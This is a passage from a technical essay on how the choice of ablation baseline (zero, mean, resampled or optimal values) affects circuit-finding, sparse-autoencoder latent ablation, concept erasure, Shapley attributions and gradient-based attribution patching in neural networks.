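$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{everything ablated})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{everything ablated})}$$

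Here m is the logit difference. The score is 0 when the circuit does no better than a fully ablated model and 1 when it matches the full model. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at many circuit sizes and report the average distance from 1, so a lower average is better. The table gives their results for edge attribution patching, a search method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each connection. They ran it with three kinds of ablation.

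| Test | Counterfactual | Mean | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Model with a known circuit (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Circuits found with counterfactual ablation did best on all three tests of faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the search then resembles the evaluation. The last row gives a check that doesn't use ablation in the evaluation. They trained a model to contain a known circuit and scored the search by whether it ranked the right connections highest. Counterfactual ablation came last there, though by a small margin and on a single model. The benchmark is therefore good evidence for searching and testing with the same ablation, but much weaker evidence that counterfactual ablation is the best.

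The benchmark also does not fully test optimal ablation. Li and Janson recommend fitting the constants and the circuit together, but the benchmark fitted the constants beforehand to save computation. A later competition based on the benchmark produced other ways to improve the search. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports good results from combining several methods and from filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

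Some conclusions hold when the ablation method changes. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks, from addition to science questions, on five language models with up to 4 billion parameters. They asked whether a task's circuit is necessary for that task and specific to it. Their main experiments used zero ablation, which they describe as arbitrary, so they repeated the experiments with mean activations over altered prompts.

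They measured necessity as the extra accuracy a model loses when they ablate its circuit rather than a random set of the same size and type, divided by its original accuracy. They measured specificity as the accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit, minus the average it loses when they ablate the other tasks' circuits. The results below are averages for circuits found with a version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients along a path, as Integrated Gradients does.

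| Circuit made of | Measure | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Necessity | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Specificity, in percentage points | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Neurons | Necessity | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Neurons | Specificity, in percentage points | 29.4 | 36.1 |

Under both zero and mean ablation, a circuit made of heads and MLP blocks is necessary for its task but hardly specific to it, because ablating another task's circuit lowers accuracy almost as much. Circuits made of neurons are much more specific. The accuracy losses under the two ablations are closely correlated, at 0.97 for heads and MLP blocks and 0.86 for neurons, but the agreement is weaker in some cases. With a second search method, for example, the necessity of neuron circuits in one Llama model is 0.49 under zero ablation and 0.36 under mean ablation.

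These findings are compatible with those of Miller and colleagues. Li and Subramani compare two ablated sets of components, so damage that the replacement value does to both tends to cancel out, whereas a faithfulness percentage lacks this control. They also base their conclusions on large differences, such as 0.7 points versus 29.4, which can persist despite changes that would move a single score from 87% to above 100%.

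However, this check covers only part of the procedure. Li and Subramani changed the ablation they used to test the circuits, but they found the circuits the same way each time, by comparing original prompts with altered ones. They did not repeat the tests with resample ablation, which gave the second-largest loss in GPT-2 small, after zero ablation, or with optimal ablation, which gave the smallest.

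## Choosing an off value for sparse features and concept directions

Neurons and attention heads have no activation value that plainly means "off". A sparse autoencoder is a second model, trained to rewrite a network's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Each learned direction is called a latent, and its activation is exactly zero on most inputs, which makes zero a natural candidate for the baseline. Zero works well for a latent that acts alone, but when latents depend on one another, switching one off can disturb the network more than switching off the whole group. If researchers instead study a concept as a single direction, without a sparse autoencoder, the meaning of zero along that direction depends on where the activations are centred.

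### How latents rebuild an activation

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation x by

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Here d_j is the direction of latent j, z_j is its nonnegative activation, and b is a constant. The error, e = x − x̂, is the part of x that the reconstruction misses. Delisle and Tan (2026) trained such models on several networks in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In GPT-2 small, each activation x is a list of 768 numbers, and their autoencoder reconstructs it from at most 64 of its 3,072 latents. In a sentence about a violin, the active latents might include one for musical instruments, while thousands of others stay at zero.

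Zero is an ordinary value for a sparse latent, and setting a latent to zero has no effect on an input where it is already off. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, zeroed latents to look for ones that detect grammatical errors. They took pairs of sentences that differ in one word, one grammatical and one not, and picked the latents that were more active on the ungrammatical ones. A latent that detected only errors would be off in a correct sentence, so zeroing it would leave that sentence's probability unchanged.

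In GPT-2 small, zeroing the 15 best candidate latents raised the log-probability of sentences with subject–verb agreement errors by 0.26, but it also raised the log-probability of the correct sentences by 0.23. Zeroing random latents lowered both by about 0.02. Since zeroing an inactive latent does nothing, some of the candidates must have been active in the correct sentences too.

### Keeping or dropping the error

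There are two ways to carry out the ablation. One subtracts the latent's contribution from the original activation:

$$\tilde{x} = x - z_j d_j$$

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses this formula, summed over several latents. Li and Subramani describe an equivalent procedure in which they write the activation as the reconstruction plus the error, set the latent to zero and leave the error unchanged. The other way drops the error and passes only the reconstruction, with the latent set to zero, to the later layers.

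Suppose an activation is 10, its reconstruction is 9 (an error of 1), one latent contributes 2, and the rest of the network squares what it receives. If we keep the error, removing the latent changes the output from 100 to 64, an effect of 36. If we drop the error, the output is 81 with the latent and 49 without it, an effect of 32. Comparing 49 with the original 100 would overstate the effect as 51, because 19 of that comes from dropping the error.

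A study that drops the error therefore needs a comparison run in which the reconstruction replaces the activation and every latent keeps its value. Hardy and Padó use one, as do Delisle and Tan. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does the same for an aircraft image classifier, and finds that suppressing a single latent usually makes little difference.

Keeping the error avoids this complication, but some of the concept may remain in the error. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the variance in its activations, but almost all of that variance lies along a single direction. The autoencoders miss a third of the variance outside that direction, and an ablation that keeps the error leaves that third untouched.

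### Zero or the mean

Suppose the latent for musical instruments has an activation of 20 on 1% of words and 0 on all others. Its mean is 0.2.

| | On the 1% of words | On the other 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | 20 | 0 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The two ablations are nearly the same on words where the latent was active. On all other words, zero ablation changes nothing, while mean ablation activates the latent slightly, even in text unrelated to instruments. The latent may also never take the value 0.2. Li and Subramani use autoencoders that set any activation below a latent's threshold to zero. If the instrument latent's threshold were 5, its activation would always be either 0 or at least 5.

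Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tried both zero and mean ablation on tasks such as completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". For that prompt, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9%, and zeroing one latent raised it to 40.3%. They tested 457 latent-task pairs in this model across ten tasks. In at least 130 of these pairs, the latent was never active at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. Zeroing such a latent can affect the answer only through earlier words. Mean ablation also changes the activation at the end of the prompt, so it tests the latent where it is normally inactive.

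Zero better fits a question such as "What if this text did not mention instruments?" The mean makes more sense for a latent that is active on nearly every word, because zero is unusual for it.

The choice also matters when researchers ablate every latent at once. If the reconstructions are right on average, the average activation equals b plus the sum of the latents' mean contributions. Setting every latent to its mean therefore produces the average activation, while setting them all to zero leaves only b, which can be far from the average.

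### Latents that cancel

Setting a latent to zero can be a poor way to remove only that latent, even when zero is an ordinary value for each latent. Delisle and Tan trace the problem to massive activations, which are extremely large values at a few positions in a text, often the first. In the middle layers of the ten language models they studied, 70% to 99.9% of the variance in activations lay along one direction, the first principal component.

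An autoencoder has to rebuild this dominant direction, and a single latent that points along it would be enough. But several latents that point mostly elsewhere can do it just as well if their other parts cancel. Delisle and Tan show this with two latents. Let v be the dominant direction, let u be a direction at right angles to it, and let both have length 1. The latents point at an angle θ on either side of v:

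$$d_+ = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u \qquad\qquad d_- = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u$$

To rebuild an activation of size 1 along v, each latent needs an activation of 1/(2 cos θ). At 80 degrees, that is 2.88.

| | Along v | Along u |
|---|---|---|
| First latent contributes | 0.5 | 2.84 |
| Second latent contributes | 0.5 | −2.84 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 |

If we zero both latents, the reconstruction loses its component of 1 along v, for a squared error of 1. If we zero only the second, the reconstruction loses 0.5 along v and gains 2.84 along u, a direction in which the original activation had no component. The squared error is then 0.5² + 2.84² ≈ 8.3, about 8.3 times the error from zeroing both.

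In general the ratio is 1/(4 cos² θ). It is ¼ when both latents point along v, reaches 1 at 60 degrees, and is about 33 at 85 degrees. Single removals make each latent look very important, whereas the Shapley value would give each half of the joint effect of 1.

In Li and Janson's terms, most of this error is spoofing, because the ablation introduces a component along u that accounts for 8.04 of the 8.3. Keeping the autoencoder's reconstruction error doesn't help, because the ablation still subtracts the second latent's entire contribution, including its component along u.

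The construction shows that cancellation is possible, and Delisle and Tan also tested whether it happens in real networks. They took the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage, and split each one's contribution into a part along the dominant direction and a part outside it. They then removed the whole contribution or only one part, and measured the increase in the network's loss at predicting the next word. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-7B:

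| | Whole contribution | Part along the dominant direction | Part outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents removed one at a time, increases added up | 5.50 | 0.28 | 5.07 |
| All 50 removed together | 5.65 | 4.43 | 1.98 |

When latents were removed one at a time, nearly all the damage came from the parts outside the dominant direction. In GPT-2 small, those parts alone reproduced 97.5% of the damage from single removals. When all 50 latents were removed together, most of the damage came from losing the dominant direction. Cancellation would produce this pattern.

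The two-latent example is a simplification, since it implies that countless combinations of latents would rebuild the dominant direction equally well. But when Delisle and Tan retrained only the latents most aligned with that direction, from 40 random starts across eight models, none of the results came within 1% of the original reconstruction error.

### How the replacement rule changes the ranking

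Many combinations can rebuild the dominant direction, so an autoencoder retrained from a different random start tends to find different ones. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by the damage from zeroing them and counted how many of the top 50 recurred in a second training run. A latent counts as recurring if its direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some latent in the other run. In GPT-2 small, only 5.5% of the top 50 recurred, compared with 47% of all latents.

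The ranking was repeated with four other kinds of replacement value to test whether using zero was responsible. One test used each latent's mean, and the other three resampled its activations from other text. Of those three, the first could draw any value for any word, including zero. The second left zeros unchanged and replaced each positive activation with another positive one. The third did the same but drew from similar positions in the text. The table gives the percentage of the top 50 that recurred in each test.

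| Replacement | GPT-2 small | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5.5 | 6 | 6 | 39.5 | 92 |
| Mean | 4 | 2 | 6 | 39.5 | 95 |
| Any value | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 92.5 |
| Zeros stay zero | 83 | 27.5 | 52 | 96.5 | 92.5 |
| Zeros stay zero, similar position | 87 | 42.5 | 52 | 97.5 | 92.5 |

For GPT-2 small, the share rises from 4% to 83% when zeros stay zero, and to 87% when the draws also match position. The network and its autoencoders are the same in each case, so the difference comes entirely from the replacement rule. The low figure under zero ablation is therefore poor evidence that the network's important features are unstable.

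The first resampling rule gives results close to zero ablation because a latent that is active on 1% of words has zero activation on the other 99%, so a random draw nearly always switches it off. The other two rules keep the latent on wherever it was on, at a plausible strength. I suspect this roughly preserves the cancellation, especially if the latents that rebuild the dominant direction have similar activations each time.

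Resampling with fixed zeros measures how much a latent's strength matters when the latent is on. It never switches the latent off, so these results do not make it a better off value. The instrument latent in the earlier example always has an activation of 20 when active, so resampling would replace 20 with 20 and show no effect, even if the network relied on the latent completely.

The improvement is also incomplete in some models. In Pythia-1.4B, fewer than half of the top 50 recurred under any rule. In Gemma-2-9B, where the dominant direction accounts for a smaller share of the variance, most of the top 50 recurred under each rule. For models other than GPT-2 small, the resampling tests covered only some of the latents.

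Delisle and Tan's remedy changes the autoencoder rather than the replacement value. They remove the dominant direction from the activations before training and add it back to the reconstruction. In GPT-2 small, 73% of the top 50 latents then recurred under zero ablation, and between 77.5% and 89% under the three resampling rules. The choice of replacement value matters much less once the latents no longer have to rebuild that direction together. For an existing autoencoder, they suggest leaving out of the ranking any latents that are partly aligned with the dominant direction. In GPT-2 small, this reduced the average damage of zeroing a top-50 latent from 0.097 to 0.013, so most of the apparent importance had come from the excluded latents.

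A recurring direction doesn't guarantee a recurring effect, though. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) paired latents from separately trained autoencoders for image networks by matching their directions as closely as possible. Li then removed each latent of a pair in turn and tested whether the two removals changed the network's output in nearly the same way. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed this test, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the autoencoder. When Li kept every direction the same but shuffled which inputs activated each latent, no pair passed. Delisle and Tan's percentages compare only directions, so they may overstate how often an ablation would give the same result in another run.

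### Setting a direction to a reference value

Researchers can also study a concept without an autoencoder, by finding one direction that tracks it. A common method takes the difference between the average activations on two kinds of text, such as polite and blunt requests. Let u be that direction, with length 1, and let h be an activation. The projection h·u measures how far h lies along u. The following edit sets the projection to a reference value m and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged:

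$$h \leftarrow h - \bigl((h \cdot u) - m\bigr)\,u$$

People often leave m out, which sets it to 0. This replaces the old projection with a particular value, even though it looks like pure removal. Suppose the projection is 8 for blunt requests and 12 for polite ones, which are equally common. Setting it to 0 removes the difference but moves every request well past the blunt end of the usual range. Setting it to the mean of 10 also removes the difference, and moves each request by only 2.

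Now suppose we subtract 10u from every activation and have the next layer add it back. The network computes the same function as before, but the projections are now −2 and 2. Setting them to 0 has the same effect as setting them to 10 in the original network. More generally, if we add a constant c to every activation and compensate in the next layer, m = 0 in the new network corresponds to m = −c·u in the old one. "Setting the direction to zero" can therefore mean setting it to any value, depending on where the origin is. The mean avoids this problem because it moves with the activations. Zeroing a latent also avoids it, as long as the autoencoder's constant b moves with them too.

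### Erasing a concept around the mean

An earlier treatment of concept removal already used the mean in this way. *LEACE* (2023) describes a method that changes activations as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from detecting a concept. It proves that this requires every group, such as nouns and verbs, to have the same average activation. The edit is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,\bigl(x - \mathbb{E}[X]\bigr)$$

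Here W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions that distinguish the groups, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The method is called affine because it allows a constant shift as well as a multiplication, and the shift keeps the average activation unchanged. If there are two groups and the activations already vary equally in all directions, the formula reduces to the edit above, with m as the mean projection.

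Using the mean as the off value changes the activations least, because an edit that shifts the average activation by c adds c² to the smallest possible mean squared change. For the requests, m = 10 gives a mean squared change of 4, and m = 0 gives (64 + 144)/2 = 104, which is 4 + 10². Both values hide politeness equally well from a classifier that reads the edited direction. The constant that changes the network's output least may be different, and optimal ablation fits that constant.

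In one experiment, *LEACE* erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. The loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. SAL, an older method that removes the same information without a constant shift, raised it to 3.24. Anyone who used only SAL would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech. The missing shift may explain some of the extra damage, but SAL also ignores correlations between features, and the experiment did not separate the two effects.

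*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) still uses the method as its main way of erasing a concept across a whole dataset, but notes a limit. Even when two groups have the same average, a linear score can rank members of one group above members of the other more often than chance.

### A mean taken from ordinary text

The mean has to be computed over some set of inputs. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) studied how a language model's answer to one question influences its answer to the next. For example, Armstrong inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to "Is chess a sport?", then measured how the model answered "Is chess mainly a hobby?" The direction u was the average difference between activations after "Yes" and after "No". The reference value m was the mean projection over 100 Wikipedia passages, excluding the first token.

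Setting the projection onto u to m across a band of layers left at most 15% of the first answer's influence in each of 19 models trained to follow instructions. Doing the same with a random direction left at least 75%. This is good evidence that the influence depends on u, but it doesn't show that m was neutral, because setting both versions of the conversation to any other shared value would also have removed the difference between them along u. The edit's side effects are a better test of whether m was neutral.

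Including the first token in the edit raised Gemma-2-27B's perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, to 15.4 times its normal level. When Armstrong left the first token unedited, perplexity rose by only 10% in Gemma-2-27B and by at most 1.3% in the other 18 models. The first token often has massive activations, so a mean taken from ordinary words may be a poor reference value for it. This cannot fully explain the damage, because how far the edit moved the first token did not predict which models were damaged most. The damage tended to be greater when u was closer to the first principal component of ordinary text.

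The edit also changed answers to questions asked on their own, where there was no earlier answer to remove. Even when the edit skipped the first token, Qwen3-4B gave the same answer as before to only 66% of the questions, and Qwen3-1.7B to 60%. Armstrong concludes that u carries part of a model's general tendency to answer yes or no. The reference text may also have contributed, because Wikipedia articles seldom answer yes-or-no questions. Their mean projection need not lie midway between "Yes" and "No", so using it as the off value could push every answer in one direction. A mean over the same questions asked on their own would be a better off value for estimating what a model would have answered without an earlier commitment.

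## Dividing credit among internal features that act together

Removing one of the cancelling latents that Delisle and Tan studied does more damage than removing all of them. Features that can replace one another cause the opposite problem. Removing either one alone changes nothing, as with the two right-hand gloves, but the Shapley value still gives both credit. But computing the Shapley value takes many more runs of the network, so researchers often estimate attributions from gradients instead.

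### Two heads that do the same job

Suppose attention heads A and B are both on for some input, and the network outputs 1 if at least one of them is on and 0 otherwise. Take "off" as the baseline. Ablating either head alone leaves the output at 1 because the other is still on, but ablating both lowers it to 0. To compute the Shapley values, start with both heads off and turn them on one at a time. The first head adds 1 and the second adds nothing. Each head comes first in one of the two possible orders, so averaging over the orders gives each a Shapley value of 0.5.

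Now suppose the researcher replaces each head's activation with one from another input, drawn separately for each head, and each head is on for half of those inputs. With both heads replaced, at least one is still on three quarters of the time, so the output averages 0.75. Restoring the first head to its actual value adds 0.25 and restoring the second adds nothing, so each head receives 0.125 when averaged over the two possible orders. The network is the same as before, but the scores are lower because the baseline already supplies most of the output.

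If the network instead needs both heads, ablating either one to "off" lowers the output by 1, so the two single-ablation effects add up to 2 even though the output is only 1. Each head's Shapley value is 0.5 with the off baseline and 0.375 with the random replacement.

| Heads at their actual values | Either suffices, baseline off | Either suffices, baseline on half the time | Both needed, baseline off | Both needed, baseline on half the time |
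|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each head | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

Drawing the two replacements separately also matters because, if both come from the same other input and the heads are always on or off together, each head scores 0.25 whether the network needs only one of them or both.

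To test one of two attention heads, a researcher can ablate it while the other is on or restore it while the other is ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that ablating finds heads that are both needed but misses heads that can replace each other, while restoring does the reverse. For two features, the Shapley value is the average of these two effects. With more features, it also includes the effects measured when only some of the other features are on.

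Many studies have intervened on features only by ablating them. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment that zeroed each of the 144 heads of BERT, an early language model, one at a time. Most heads contributed very little, so the model could lose any one of those heads, but it could still depend on them as a group.

With the off baseline, the Shapley value can't distinguish a head that has a substitute from a head that needs a partner, because it gives both 0.5. The joint effect of the two heads, which Ren and colleagues computed for groups of inputs, is −1 for substitutes and +1 for partners. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) looked for both patterns among ten of GPT-2 small's heads on the names task, using mean ablation. Ten heads form only 1,024 coalitions, and the analysis took about 21 minutes on one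 CPU. The strongest redundancy was between a head in layer 3 and one in layer 5 that both help detect a repeated name. Their synergy minus their redundancy was −0.226.

### Self-repair

Some substitutes start working only after an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this in a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements, such as which sport an athlete plays. They measured each attention layer's contribution to the model's score for its top answer in two ways. The direct effect counts only what the layer itself adds to the final score, with every other part held at its original activation. The total effect is the change in the score after an ordinary ablation, when later layers recompute their activations. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be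 larger because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, later layers compensated. Attention layer 20 contributed more, and late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost score.

The model had these backups even though DeepMind trained it without dropout, which researchers had suspected of causing them. McGrath and colleagues also used resample ablation, with activations from 15 other prompts. Other components still compensated despite these realistic replacement values, whereas in the earlier example of modules M1, M2 and M3, resampling M2 did not activate its backup. A small ablation effect is therefore poor evidence that a component is unimportant, whichever of these replacement values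 is used.

Self-repair also makes it less clear how to divide the credit. Suppose head P contributes 1 to the output, while head Q contributes nothing unless P is ablated, in which case it contributes 0.7. Ablating P costs 0.3 and ablating Q costs nothing. The Shapley values depend on what the heads in a coalition do while others are absent:

| Heads in the coalition | They recompute their activations | They keep their original activations |
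|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| P only | 1 | 1 |
| Q only | 0.7 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of P | 0.65 | 1 |
| Shapley value of Q | 0.35 | 0 |

If the heads are held at their original activations, the credit reflects what happened on this input. If they are allowed to recompute, the credit also reflects what Q would have done without P. The two rules agree for features in the same layer, because those features cannot affect one another. For features spread over several layers, a researcher has to choose a rule as well as a baseline.

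### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, computed Shapley values across whole image classifiers, treating each filter as a player. A filter is a component of a convolutional network that scans an image for one pattern. The value of a coalition is the network's performance, usually its accuracy on a set of images, when only the filters in the coalition work normally. Those filters recompute their outputs without any retraining of the network.

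Ghorbani and Zou use "zero out" to mean fixing each absent filter's output at its mean over a set of validation images. They preferred the mean because it preserves the average signal that later layers receive. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang, 2026) also uses the mean. Its method freezes the filters with the highest Shapley values so that a network can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones.

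Other work in this line uses zero as the baseline. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) multiplies the output of each absent attention head by zero. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) sets absent neurons to zero and proves that a neuron that is inactive on an input then always has a Shapley value of zero. With a mean baseline, such a neuron can receive credit if it is usually active. *MinShap* (2026), which adapts the Shapley value to redundant features, also sets absent heads and MLP blocks to zero. It assumes that if adding a component to a coalition has no effect, adding it to a larger coalition has no effect either. Two heads that are both needed violate this assumption, because each has no effect unless the other is present.

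Shapley values add up to the difference between the full network's performance and its performance at the baseline, which for Ghorbani and Zou is every filter set to its mean. They describe the sum as the full network's performance, whereas *Shapley Head Pruning* explicitly subtracts the performance with all heads removed. Subtracting the baseline hardly changes the total for Ghorbani and Zou's Inception-v3 network, which chooses among 1,000 classes, because guessing is right about 0.1% of the time. It matters for their other network, which classifies faces as male or female with 98% accuracy. A network that gives every face the same answer would still be right on 40% or 60% of their test images, so the filters' values add up to only 58 or 38 percentage points.

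Inception-v3 has 17,216 filters, so calculating their Shapley values exactly would require evaluating 2^17,216 coalitions, a number with more than 5,000 digits. Ghorbani and Zou instead remove the filters one at a time in a random order and record how much performance falls at each step. The average fall from removing a filter, taken over many random orders, estimates its Shapley value, since removing filters in a random order is the same as adding them in the reverse order.

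They also stop each order early, counting all the remaining filters as contributing nothing once accuracy drops below a threshold. Removing a random 10% of the filters is enough to break Inception-v3, so this avoids most of the computation. The threshold is 20% in one appendix and 10% in another. At 20%, up to 20 of the network's 74 percentage points of accuracy are not credited to any filter.

The network is so fragile that most orders stop after fewer than 1,500 removals. A filter that nothing can replace earns credit whenever it is among those removals, which happens in up to about 9% of orders. Two filters that can replace each other earn credit only if both are among them, in fewer than 1% of orders. The Shapley value therefore gives substitutes much less credit here than in the example with two heads.

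A last shortcut is to stop sampling a filter once its estimate is precise enough for the task. Ghorbani and Zou wanted the 100 most important filters, so they kept sampling only those whose estimates were too uncertain to place above or below the cut-off. On the face classifier, with its 2,976 filters, this took 8.7% of the samples that plain sampling did, and the two methods' rankings correlated at 0.988.

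Even with these shortcuts, the computation for Inception-v3 took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. Ghorbani and Zou put the total at about 45 million forward passes. It is unclear what they counted. They report 3,000 orders with up to 1,500 removals each, which makes about 4.5 million evaluations, each on a batch of 128 images.

The scores identified filters that matter. Removing the top 10 lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters changed nothing. In the face classifier, removing the filters with the most negative scores, those that most reduced performance on a balanced set of faces, raised accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%. But these tests set the removed filters to the same mean values used to define the scores, so they don't show that the ranking would hold for another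 baseline.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the effect of an ablation without performing it. The estimate multiplies the distance between a feature's actual activation h_i and its replacement b_i by the gradient at the actual activation:

$$\text{fall in output} \approx (h_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i}$$

This takes one backward pass per prompt, whereas ablating the features one at a time takes a separate run for each. The formula is exact if the output changes linearly between the two activations, but it can be badly wrong if the output levels off or bends.

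*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) builds the two arrangements of heads into a toy transformer. Let x be the sum of the two heads' activations, each 1 when on and 0 when off. If either head suffices, the output is 1 − max(0, 1 − x), the function from the DeepLIFT example, which levels off once x reaches 1. If both are needed, the output is max(0, x − 1), which has a slope of 1 when both heads are on.

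| Score of each head, baseline off | Either suffices | Both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating one head | 0 | 1 |
| Attribution patching | 0 | 1 |
| Restoring one head after ablating both | 1 | 0 |
| Baseline Shapley | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Attribution patching estimates the single ablations exactly, so it misses the substitutes too. Integrated Gradients finds them because its path starts with both heads off, where an increase in either head still raises the output. The circuit-finding tools in *Mechanist* (2026), a system for automated research on neural networks, include a version of attribution patching that uses Integrated Gradients and a slower method that intervenes on connections one at a time.

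Attributions averaged over a path still depend on the baseline. If each head is on for half of all inputs, its mean activation is 0.5. With both heads at their means, x is 1, and a network that needs only one head outputs 1. Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients then give both heads zero, while the random replacement gave them 0.125 each. Mean ablation can therefore give redundant heads no credit when resample ablation gives them some.

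### Integrated Gradients between two activations

To apply Integrated Gradients inside a network, a researcher moves one layer's activations in a straight line from a baseline to their actual values and tracks the effect on the output or on a feature in a later layer. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post from an AI safety organisation, argues for this method. It starts from four standard conditions, which narrow the options to methods that follow a path, or an average of several paths, from the baseline to the actual activation.

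A layer's activations are a point in a space, and we can describe that point using any set of axes, including ones that do not correspond to single neurons. Apollo Research adds the condition that if one axis runs straight from the baseline to the point, that axis should get all the credit, because the point differs from the baseline only along it.

For example, take a baseline of (0, 0) and an activation of (3, 4). On axes rotated so that one passes through the activation, the activation is (5, 0). A path that changes the first neuron and then the second goes through (3, 0), which is (1.8, −2.4) on the rotated axes. The second rotated coordinate moves away from zero and back, so it can receive credit even though it is zero at both ends. Only the straight line avoids such detours for every function. This is a good reason to use Integrated Gradients when searching for meaningful directions.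 It matters less once a researcher has chosen particular features, such as heads or latents, because the question is then about those features rather than other axes.

The post leaves the choice of baseline open. The two obvious candidates, the mean activation and zero, both cause inconsistencies when researchers trace credit through several layers. In the earlier squaring example, the mean activation of 3 produces an output of 9, but the outputs average 13. Scores for the first layer then account for the difference from 9, while scores for the next layer use 13 as their baseline. Zero has the same problem with functions such as the sigmoid, which outputs 0.5 rather than 0 when its input is 0.

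There is also no agreed way to combine scores from many inputs. Apollo Research squares them, averages the squares and takes the square root. This stops positive and negative scores from cancelling, but the combined scores no longer add up to the output.

One commenter on the post doubted that the gradient near the baseline should count. For two heads that can replace each other, all the credit from Integrated Gradients comes from the half of the path nearer the baseline, where both heads are less than half on. Ignoring that half would again leave both heads with no credit, but including it means relying on how the network responds to activations it may never produce in ordinary use.

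The method's main practical advantage is speed when there are many connections to score. Apollo Research estimates in the discussion of the post that ablating every connection between two layers with d features each takes d² forward passes, while Integrated Gradients takes d for each step on the path. With 768 features and 50 steps, that is 589,824 forward passes compared with 38,400, although each Integrated Gradients step also needs a backward pass.

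### Scores that agree with one another

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested whether such scores predict the effects of real interventions. Xie and Al-Moubayed used sentences from film reviews and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 latents for GPT-2 small. They trained probes to classify the sentences as positive or negative from the latents' activations at the last token. They then scored each latent's contribution to the probe's output with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a method that uses the same formula as attribution patching. Finally, they changed latents inside GPT-2 and measured how much more strongly it favoured "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

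For a probe that was a small neural network, the three methods' rankings of 116 latents correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. Their scores correlated much more weakly with the effects of intervening on the latents. When Xie and Al-Moubayed increased each latent at the last token, the correlation with the size of the effect was about 0.28 for both SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and 0.20 for the third method. None of the three predicted the sign of the effect. When they ablated a sample of 20 latents, they found no significant correlations, but 20 is too few to rule out a moderate one.

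Agreement between the three methods is weak evidence that they are right, because they all explained the same probe and took their baselines from the same 100 training sentences. SHAP used the sentences as a random sample, and the other two methods used the sentences' mean. The ablations instead set latents to zero.

Suppose a latent averages 1 over the background sentences and has a positive weight in a linear probe. On a sentence where its activation is 0.5, SHAP gives it a negative score because 0.5 is below average. Setting it to zero would lower the probe's output, which suggests a positive contribution. On a sentence where the latent is off, SHAP still gives it a negative score, but ablating it does nothing. SHAP compares the activation with its average, while ablation compares it with zero, and this mismatch may explain part of the gap between scores and ablations. This is an inference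 from the set-up, since Xie and Al-Moubayed did not repeat the ablations with a matching baseline. The mismatch cannot explain the whole gap, because their main test increased latents instead of ablating them, and the scores were for a probe while the interventions acted on GPT-2.

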